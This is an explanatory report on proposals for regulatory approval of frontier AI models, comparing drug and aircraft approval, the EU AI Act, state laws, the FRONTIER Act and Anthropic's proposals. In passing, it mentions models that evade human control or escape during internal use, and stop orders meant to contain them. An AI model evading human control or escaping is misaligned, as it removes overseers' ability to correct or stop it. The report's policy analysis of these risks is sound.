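# Regulatory approval of frontier AI models before training, before release and after release

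## How the approval loop works and where the idea comes from

Under regulatory approval of frontier AI models, a company may not train, or may not release, one of the most capable AI models until a public authority has agreed. Companies can sell most products without prior approval, and the authorities step in if something goes wrong. Governments require prior approval for a few things, such as new medicines, aircraft designs and nuclear plants, where a mistake can kill many people before anyone can correct it. Since 2023, a number of researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed adding the largest AI models to that list.

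A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The developer is the company that trains it and applies for approval. The regulator is the public body with the legal power to approve, restrict or stop the model.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model is at bottom a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds to an input. Training finds the numbers. In the first and longest part, pretraining, the developer feeds the model a huge body of text, often a significant fraction of the useful internet, and has it predict the next word or piece of a word, over and over, usually for months. This accounts for nearly all of the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model. A developer can work that number out before it starts, so several proposals use it to decide which models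 a regulator should see at all, typically with a line at 10²⁶ FLOP. (GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, took about a fifth of that, by the figure that Belfield (2024) gives in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.)

Further training then turns a model with broad knowledge into, for example, a helpful assistant. The developer also uses this stage to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. By this time the developer's own staff are often working with the model. This is internal use, which means use inside the company before a public release or without one. The developer can release the model through a website, through a paid connection that lets other firms build it into their software, or as weights that anyone can download and nobody can take back. After release, the developer keeps changing the model by fixing bad behaviour, connecting new tools and opening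 it to new groups of users. A material change is a change to the model, its tools or its users that is large enough to require a new review.

A developer can test partly trained versions of its model, switch off the safeguards and read its own records of what went wrong, while outsiders get only the finished product. Much of what developers know about their models stays proprietary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share how they develop models and assess risks.

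The developer doesn't know everything either, because some abilities are discovered only after release. For instance, users found that telling a language model to reason step by step made it much better at solving problems. The public knows less than the developer, and a regulator can close much of that gap by demanding documents and access. Discovering what nobody yet knows requires new tests, which legal power alone won't produce.

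### Once through the loop

Suppose a developer wants to train Model A, a hypothetical frontier model. It starts by writing a proposal, which contains its own risk assessment, its evidence and the safeguards it commits to. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as refusal training, monitoring, limits on who gets access, or protection of the model's files against theft. The central part of the proposal is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe in a specific setting. Operators of nuclear plants also have to write safety cases. Nobody can check the general claim that Model A is safe, so the safety case makes a narrower claim that people can check, or at least argue usefully about, such as that employees can use Model A on the company's own network without its weights getting out.

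The proposal then goes to independent reviewers, who are experts or organisations outside the developer. They examine it and advise the regulator. Much of what they examine is evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Reviewers may repeat some of these tests and add their own. The regulator makes the decision, because a refusal needs legal force and someone must be accountable for the decision.

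That decision will often be an approval with conditions. A condition is a binding requirement, and breaching it can suspend or end the approval. For Model A, one condition might require the developer to pause training and report back if a half-trained version scores far above the forecast in the proposal. Training then produces new evidence, which the developer includes in the next proposal, for release. Public use produces more evidence. The approval loop is this cycle of proposal, independent review, decision and new evidence, repeated at each stage.

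Before training, the regulator can still prevent a dangerous model from being built, and can find out that a developer's security is too weak before there is a model to steal. Before release, reviewers can test the model itself instead of relying on a forecast, while few people are exposed to it. After release, the regulator learns what a very large number of users, some of them hostile, manage to do with the model.

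### What other kinds of regulation do instead

Policymakers may have to make decisions about AI before they have clear evidence of what a model can do, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". Approval differs from its main alternatives most in what happens in the meantime. Under approval, a developer has to wait if nobody can tell whether a model is safe.

Under a publication duty, the developer must publish certain documents, such as its safety policy or test results, but nobody gains the power to stop it from going ahead, however alarming they find the contents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes this general approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) examines the Act's first year. A publication duty places a comparatively light burden on developers and gives journalists, customers and courts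 something to hold a company to.

Voluntary testing, in which government experts get early access to a model and look for problems, examines the model more closely but has the same weakness. Connor Dunlop, interviewed in Hendrix's *An FDA for AI?* (2023), pointed out that the UK's AI Safety Institute had to find the risks itself, which left the burden of proof on the government; under approval, the developer has to show that the model is safe. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) makes the best case for the voluntary route, contrasting American collaboration and shared technical learning with European obligations and penalties. Engineers may well speak more freely to a partner than to a regulator. But the arrangement lasts only as long as it suits the developer, and it is weakest in the most important case, when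 the testers find a serious problem and the developer disagrees.

Under liability, courts make a company pay after it has caused harm, so harmless models aren't delayed and officials don't have to guess at risks in advance. The threat of liability works well when victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can afford to pay for it, but neither is likely in a catastrophe. Salvador (2024) adds in *Certified Safe* that the largest risks from AI fall on the public while the developer collects most of the reward, so a developer acting in its own interest will accept more risk than the public would.

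People often confuse approval of a model with the policy most similar to it, a general licence for the company. A footnote in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) mentions that a government can license either an activity or the entity that carries it out. A company licence, like those banks hold, depends on the quality of the firm's staff, security and procedures. It is cheaper and faster because one check covers many models. But a company may earn its licence with one model and then train another with very different abilities. A government can require both a company licence and approval of each model.

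A further question is who should regulate. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy expected that the AI industry and the US administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a body could approve models one at a time, license companies, or only collect reports.

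Approval delays good models along with bad ones and gives officials power they can abuse, problems that the weaker instruments mostly avoid. The Cato Institute (2026) expects officials to use an AI version of drug approval to punish companies that are out of political favour, and thinks the risk is especially high for a product that people use to express themselves. This is a serious objection to any approval system without deadlines, published reasons and a route of appeal.

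### Drugs and aircraft

In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, found a way to make a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug against strep infections. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and smell, then the company shipped 633 crates around the United States, mostly for children with sore throats. About a month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. Nobody had tested the product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, for toxicity until then. An American Medical Association laboratory found that it contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining 234 gallons, but more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to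 submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug but gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse one. After thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects mainly outside the United States, amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness.

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States first studies its toxicity and dosage, then applies to the FDA to test it on people. The FDA has up to 30 days to review that application. The trials run in phases, normally three before approval, and the company uses the results of each phase to design the next. The company and the FDA agree beforehand on the outcomes a trial will measure, which makes it harder for the company to search for a flattering result later. After the trials, the company submits all its results in a new drug application, and a team of FDA experts has six to ten months to decide. In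 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop use the term "approval gates" for the points in this process where a product cannot proceed until the regulator finds the evidence sufficient. The FDA can inspect the company's data and premises throughout, and it keeps collecting reports of harm after the drug is on sale.

To get a new aircraft design approved, the manufacturer first agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the certification basis, the full set of requirements that the design has to meet. Most come from a standing federal code and are very specific. Emergency lights, for example, must give the required level of light for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Where a design has novel features that the code doesn't cover, the FAA writes special conditions. The Airbus A380 had 32 of these. The manufacturer then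 tests prototypes on the ground and in the air against each requirement, and the FAA's own pilots fly them to check the flight data. A type certificate approves the design, and a separate production certificate covers the manufacture of copies. The FAA can also ground aircraft that it has already approved, as it did with Boeing's 737-9 MAX in 2024. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes the FAA as the model for certification and the FDA as the model for gating development.

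Both analogies fit AI less well when it comes to testing. The test that would have stopped the Elixir existed, and someone ran it as soon as patients had died. For AI, Salvador counts designing reliable experiments among the five main obstacles to approval. Drug and device regulators also judge a product mostly against a narrow intended use, as the Ada Lovelace Institute report concedes, whereas a frontier model has no such use. The 1937 case also supports requiring approval only before sale. The syrup would have hurt nobody while it stayed in Massengill's laboratory, so requiring approval before training needs a different argument.

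### How the AI proposals developed

The phrase "an FDA for algorithms" goes back at least to the title of a 2017 law article by Andrew Tutt, and people keep returning to the idea. In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system, as Shibu (2026) reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*. For years people mostly used the phrase as a slogan, but four works published between 2023 and 2025 did much to turn the idea into a procedure.

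Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave the reason to regulate at every stage. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and models spread. Within a week of Meta giving researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, users had posted them on several websites. Thieves can also take a model before its release, and developers often use models internally first, so the group proposed a licence for wide release and potentially another for development. For the development licence, they had better precedents than the FDA. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections. The group thought that licensing the systems of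 2023 might be excessive, and warned that regulation can strengthen established companies, including those that some of them worked for.

Stein and Dunlop used the literature and interviews with 20 experts to examine which parts of the FDA's approach would transfer to AI. They probably valued the burden of proof most highly, together with the regulator's wide access to information. They proposed a main approval gate before a model goes on the market and a second for its use in critical or high-risk areas. Before training, they asked only that developers notify the regulator of large training runs and share information about them.

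Salvador wrote out the whole procedure, borrowing mainly from the FAA. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration takes each model through five phases, from the first idea to the period after release, and the developer needs its agreement to move from one to the next. The scheduling is clever because training takes months anyway, and the developer and the regulator use that time to write the certification basis and plan the tests. The paperwork therefore causes less delay than it does for drugs. The scheme lacks the list of requirements that makes aircraft certification work. Salvador says good requirements would be specific, comprehensive, and possible to demonstrate by experiment, but leaves others to write them.

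In a paper written in September 2024 and posted in July 2025, Belfield described something very close to the approval loop. A developer planning a training run above the compute threshold submits a structured safety case and gets comments from independent risk assessors. At first only this assessment is required. As models become more capable, regulators could also require advance approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A release gate and oversight after release follow. Belfield also proposed that governments let only compliant companies accumulate the advanced chips that frontier training requires, a measure the FDA doesn't need.

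The two later schemes differ on the role of the outside experts. Salvador puts them on a board with the regulator's officials, which accepts or rejects the developer's documents. In Belfield's scheme, the experts comment on the proposal, and any power to refuse it belongs to the regulator. Giving experts a seat on the board makes it harder for officials to ignore an awkward finding, but it also makes the experts partly responsible for the decision, so they have less reason to look for flaws in an approval afterwards.

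## What regulators can require now and what proposed laws would add

As of December 2026, a company can train a frontier model in the United States, the European Union or China without a regulator's approval. It can also release the model without approval in the United States and the European Union, although the European Commission can later order it off the market. China makes companies wait for registration before they open a chatbot to the public, but its review is mostly about the content that chatbots produce.

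Several proposals would go further. The main bill in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made three proposals: a policy framework in June, a draft bill that leaked in October, and an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in November. The table compares these proposals with current rules.

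| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses | Who reviews | Who can stop a model | At which stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Developer | European Commission, with outside experts if it wants them | European Commission, using fines if the developer refuses | Mostly after release |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | California's in force; New York's from January 2027 | Developer | No outside review before release | Nobody | Report due at release |
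| China's generative AI rules | In force since 2023 | Developer | Provincial, then national internet regulator | Internet regulator, by withholding registration | Before public release |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadline 31 December 2026 | Developer's own safety team | Auditor that the developer hires | Only the developer | No fixed stage |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, not passed | Developer | Licensed verifier for the largest developers; ordinary auditor for the next tier | Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Any, including training |
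| Anthropic's June framework | Company proposal | Developer | At least one independent evaluator | Government, which could "block or deter" | Release |
| Anthropic's October draft | Leaked draft | Developer | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Whenever the court rules |
| Amodei's November principles | Outline in an essay | Developer | Government testers or licensed outsiders | Government, through an administrative process | Training, internal use and release |

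The developer makes the first assessment in every case, as it does in the approval loop. The cases differ in whether anyone has to read the assessment before the model goes ahead, and whether that reader can act on it.

### Laws already in force

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more power over frontier models than any American law gives a regulator. It puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly meaning danger on the scale of the whole EU market. The Act presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be while training is still running. It then has to test the model, including by trying to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report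 serious incidents. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026.

The European Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and it doesn't need a court's permission. A developer that ignores such a demand faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

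Most of this happens after release. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and it doesn't require developers to wait for the Commission's approval. Under a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, signatories including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic send the Commission a report by the time of release, explaining why they judge the model's risks acceptable. They also normally bring in outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it has the same duties under the Act but lacks the easiest way to show that it meets them. The report only notifies the Commission, which reads it after the developer has decided to release the model.

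American state laws require publication and reporting but do not require a regulator's approval. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes large developers publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new frontier model. Developers must also report serious incidents and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. This last duty is unusual because it covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer that publishes a lax framework and follows it can release a dangerous model without breaking the law.

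The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators and Governor Kathy Hochul later agreed on a text that dropped the ban and came much closer to California's law. Illinois also has a statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related.

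China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company can't lawfully offer the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion until it has assessed and registered the service. The company files with the provincial branch of the internet regulator, which passes the case to the national office. The technical standard behind the review lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values", and calls for the company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

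This is decent evidence that a government can require approval before release without destroying a fast-moving AI industry, but much weaker evidence that reviewers can judge catastrophic risk. A model could answer every question in such a bank acceptably and still be able to break into a power company's network. The measures also don't cover models that a company builds and uses without offering them to the public.

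### What American companies have promised

The federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access close to an employee's.

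A company that ignores its auditor would violate no statute, but it would break a promise to the president, which could hurt a firm that wants government contracts or goodwill. Executive orders, including the AI order of 2 June 2026, don't supply the missing legal requirement, because a president can use them to direct federal agencies but not to give those agencies powers over private companies that Congress never granted.

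An industry body would have the same problem. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations analysis expected something like FINRA. FINRA can bar stockbrokers from the industry, but only because federal law requires firms that trade for the public to belong to it. A standards body for AI could only advise, not stop a model, unless Congress made its approval compulsory in the same way, or perhaps unless cloud providers and large customers refused to host or use models without it.

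### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a long way from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

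Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs interviewed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passed. But Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might now cooperate.

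The bill's duties grow with the developer's size. Every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report with each new frontier model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to write and follow a safety framework, and pay an auditor to check every year that they had followed it. At $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a company would have to hire a licensed verifier as well. The newsletter Policy Gradients stresses that the auditor would check only whether a company complies with its own framework, while the verifier would judge whether the company's safety practices are good enough.

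Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to cure diseases and earn hundreds of billions of dollars could therefore pass with much more risk than a mediocre one.

Under one clause, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact details but nothing about the model, so the requirement resembles a licence only in form. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about 1% of the daily AI spending of the smallest company the clause covers.

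The bill's power to stop a model is in its emergency section, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, which are nearly the same thresholds as in California's law. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things: given help with a weapon beyond what is publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. If criminals used a model for ten thousand separate frauds that cost $5 billion in total, this wouldn't count, because no single fraud would come near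 the $1 billion threshold.

The word "imminent" makes it unclear how freely the Secretary could stop models under the bill, and this won't be settled until the first lawsuit. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be close at hand, but not necessarily the harm. A model that could foreseeably help someone build a weapon next year arguably presents that risk today, and on this reading the Secretary could stop models fairly freely. If a judge instead took "imminent" in its everyday sense, of harm about to happen, the Secretary could act in very few cases.

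A stop would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary normally has to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. To keep the model stopped, the Secretary must issue a final order before the provisional one runs out. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

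Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by making a near-copy.

Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. That offers some protection against the political punishment that the Cato Institute fears. States could no longer impose new duties on developers in the areas of catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents this as a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork. The clause would also stop states from requiring developers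 to obtain certification "or other approval" related to catastrophic risk as a condition of training or releasing a model. If the bill passed, only Congress could create such a requirement, so California couldn't set up its own.

*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does too little to set up the office that would carry it out. The bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who has 180 days to write several sets of rules, but the fees it authorises cover only the register of developers.

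According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), a rival bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. It would also make companies build the technical means to do this, which the FRONTIER Act doesn't explicitly require. This is a sensible addition because a company with copies of a model running in many data centres, some of them belonging to customers, may not be able to obey a stop order quickly unless it has prepared for one.

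### Anthropic's three positions

Anthropic's proposals are worth taking in order, because the company's answer to the question of who can stop a model kept changing.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. These powers differ because deterrence would come from fines, and a company that expects a model to earn more than the fine can pay it and release the model anyway. The fines would depend on the company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Its proposed framework would cover models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. The paper also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework.

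*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft bill that leaked in October as much weaker. The Commerce Department couldn't stop a model by itself. It would have to petition a federal court with its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's findings, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would override the same state laws as the FRONTIER Act would, and would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

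Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributes its weaknesses to Anthropic protecting itself after a capricious administration had targeted it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued more sharply that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

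In November, Amodei listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without human involvement), and control over the pace of the whole industry. The speed limits might include a wait before a much stronger model can help build its successor. Stanton quotes Amodei as wanting government to be able to block releases, as well as internal training and deployment, when they present "an unacceptable risk to the public", under a well-defined administrative process.

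That looks like a reversal of the October draft, since in an administrative process an agency normally decides and a court reviews the decision later. "Unacceptable risk" is also an easier test to meet than the FRONTIER Act's imminent catastrophe. But the draft was a bill and this is an outline, and the October document shows how much can change when lawyers turn an outline into a bill.

### If a court must agree first

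In this example, which uses an invented timetable, an outside evaluator finds on Monday that Model A can guide an amateur through most of the work of making a dangerous virus. The developer disputes the finding and plans to publish the model's weights on Friday.

Under an approval system, the developer would have to wait for approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government might only just act in time. If the evaluator is a licensed verifier, it would have up to 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, so the referral might not arrive until Thursday. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order with immediate effect. Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department would have to write its own case, file it and persuade a judge by Friday. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency, but this judge would have to assess a dispute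 about virology under instructions not to defer to experts. If the judge took another week, the weights would already have been released, and no order could reverse that.

How much risk going to court first adds depends heavily on what the developer is about to do. If it offers Model A only through its own website, a judge who rules three weeks later can still have the model switched off, though the public is exposed to the risk for those three weeks. A late order is of very little use for published weights or for a model that might escape during internal use.

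The lack of deference would matter even if the court had plenty of time. Under the FRONTIER Act a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so a Secretary who had weighed incomplete evidence sensibly would probably win. Under the October draft the government would have to convince the judge afresh, and evidence about a new model's dangers is usually incomplete. The draft would also have the court consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, cited by Hashim, objected that it doesn't mention the harm from not blocking the model. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since it is the subject of the petition, but only the developer's lawyers could point to a list of harms in the statute that supports their side.

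Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary who issues a provisional order also decides the developer's challenge to it, and may overrule the Under Secretary, the official meant to have the expertise. Until the order becomes final, which can take 45 days, courts can review it only on constitutional grounds. That's a very long time for a company to have its main product shut off, and a hostile administration might get what it wanted just by threatening to issue an order. Anthropic's worry about this is reasonable, but Congress could address most of it by having the order take effect at once and lapse unless a judge confirms it within, say, ten days.

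Courts also have a role in an approval system. If the regulator refuses approval, the developer can sue, but the model stays unreleased until the court rules. The developer therefore bears the burden of a slow court, which the October draft places on the public instead.

### If the evaluator can't block release

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would see a company's unredacted records and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. They would also have some reason to be strict, because a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. Evaluators under Anthropic's October draft would certify themselves and hold no licence, so they would not face this penalty.

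But a verifier couldn't hold up a release. Suppose it finds that Model A's developer has no way of noticing when an employee copies the weights, which is serious but perhaps not an imminent catastrophe. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The developer must send the government a summary, with the opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original report. If the verifier finds the plan inadequate, the bill sets out no next step. The fines are for failing to hire the verifier, give it access or answer it properly, or for misleading the government. Later regulations would settle when corrective action becomes compulsory. The Secretary's emergency power probably doesn't apply, so Model A can stay on sale with the security weakness unfixed.

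Independent reviewers in an approval loop have no veto either, but the regulator reads their findings before it decides on a release. The verifier's report is due at least every six months, on a schedule the verifier chooses, and the developer can release a model without waiting for it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model, but the bill doesn't require the developer to hold the model back until the results arrive. A company that releases a new frontier model every few months could have one on the market, and its successor in training, before the government received the first report on it.

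## The developer's application: who must apply and what it must contain

An approval system holds a model back until the regulator has read the evidence, so the law must specify which companies have to submit it. The law must do this before anyone knows how dangerous their models will be, so in practice it relies on things that can be measured in advance, such as the computing power a developer plans to use or the money it spends, neither of which tracks danger very closely.

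### Triggers based on training compute

The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, while California and New York use 10²⁶. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say the main reason for using compute is that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines also call it an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

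The computation used in pretraining is usually estimated as 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the developer feeds in. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

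Model A has 5 × 10¹¹ parameters in use and 10¹⁴ training tokens (all of its figures are invented). Its pretraining therefore takes

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Only parameters "in use" count because many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the rest do no arithmetic. Model A's developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. This takes another 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and brings the total to 4 × 10²⁶, which is 40 times the EU threshold and four times the American one.

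A regulator can also check the total against the hardware. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, discusses both methods. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, then 100,000 chips need about 116 days to train Model A. An application that listed those chips and a 40-day schedule would contain a mistake or a lie. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recommends cross-checking a run's dates, compute, data and expected capability in this way.

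Training compute is easy to forecast and reasonably easy to check, but it is an incomplete measure of what a model can do. The best evidence comes from *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which discusses o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and that reasons at length before it answers. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Models like this do better with more computing time per question, which doesn't count as training compute. Developers can also run dozens of small models in parallel on one task, and the small amount of compute used to train each one doesn't show that the group is safe.

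Training methods also keep improving. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and that a model with 7 billion outperformed it by late 2023. A fixed compute threshold therefore exempts increasingly capable models every year. It also catches more models that are far from the frontier, because computing gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code, assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

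A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If Model A's developer cut the parameters in use to 10¹¹ and kept the same data, pretraining would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would add 3 × 10²⁵, bringing the total to 9 × 10²⁵, just under the American threshold. The smaller model would probably be worse, but the developer could recover some of the lost performance by having it generate more reasoning before it answers.

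A compute threshold must also specify which compute counts. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, training after the pretraining stage took perhaps 10 to 20% of a model's compute by mid-2025, up from around 1% when people first proposed these thresholds. For Model A it is 25%. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) explicitly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so this later training counts toward its threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as whether to count the compute one model uses to write training data for another, or the compute spent on a failed run that the developer restarts from an earlier save. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reported that the Commission decided to count the generation of synthetic data.

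Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, is a bigger loophole because the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The EU includes the original model's compute when it decides whether a distilled model is general-purpose, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). New York's original text covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, while California's law doesn't mention distilled models, as the legal site JD Supra pointed out.

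### Triggers based on money, capability or the whole company

California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including the revenue of companies under common control. Legislators raised this threshold from $100 million to address opponents' objections to the bill, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York replaced its threshold based on compute spending with the same $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

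A revenue threshold spares start-ups paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, train an extremely capable model, sell nothing, and stay below the threshold. A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory but could miss a small company that finds a cheap way to train a capable model. California's legislators acknowledged in the law itself that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that this may require new legislation.

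The most direct trigger for an application would be a model's capabilities, such as being able to break into a well-defended network. This can't work before training, when there is no model to test. It also gives developers a reason not to test, since a company that never tests for hacking ability never discovers that it has to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan call these incentives "quite perverse", and they are right, at least where capability is the only trigger.

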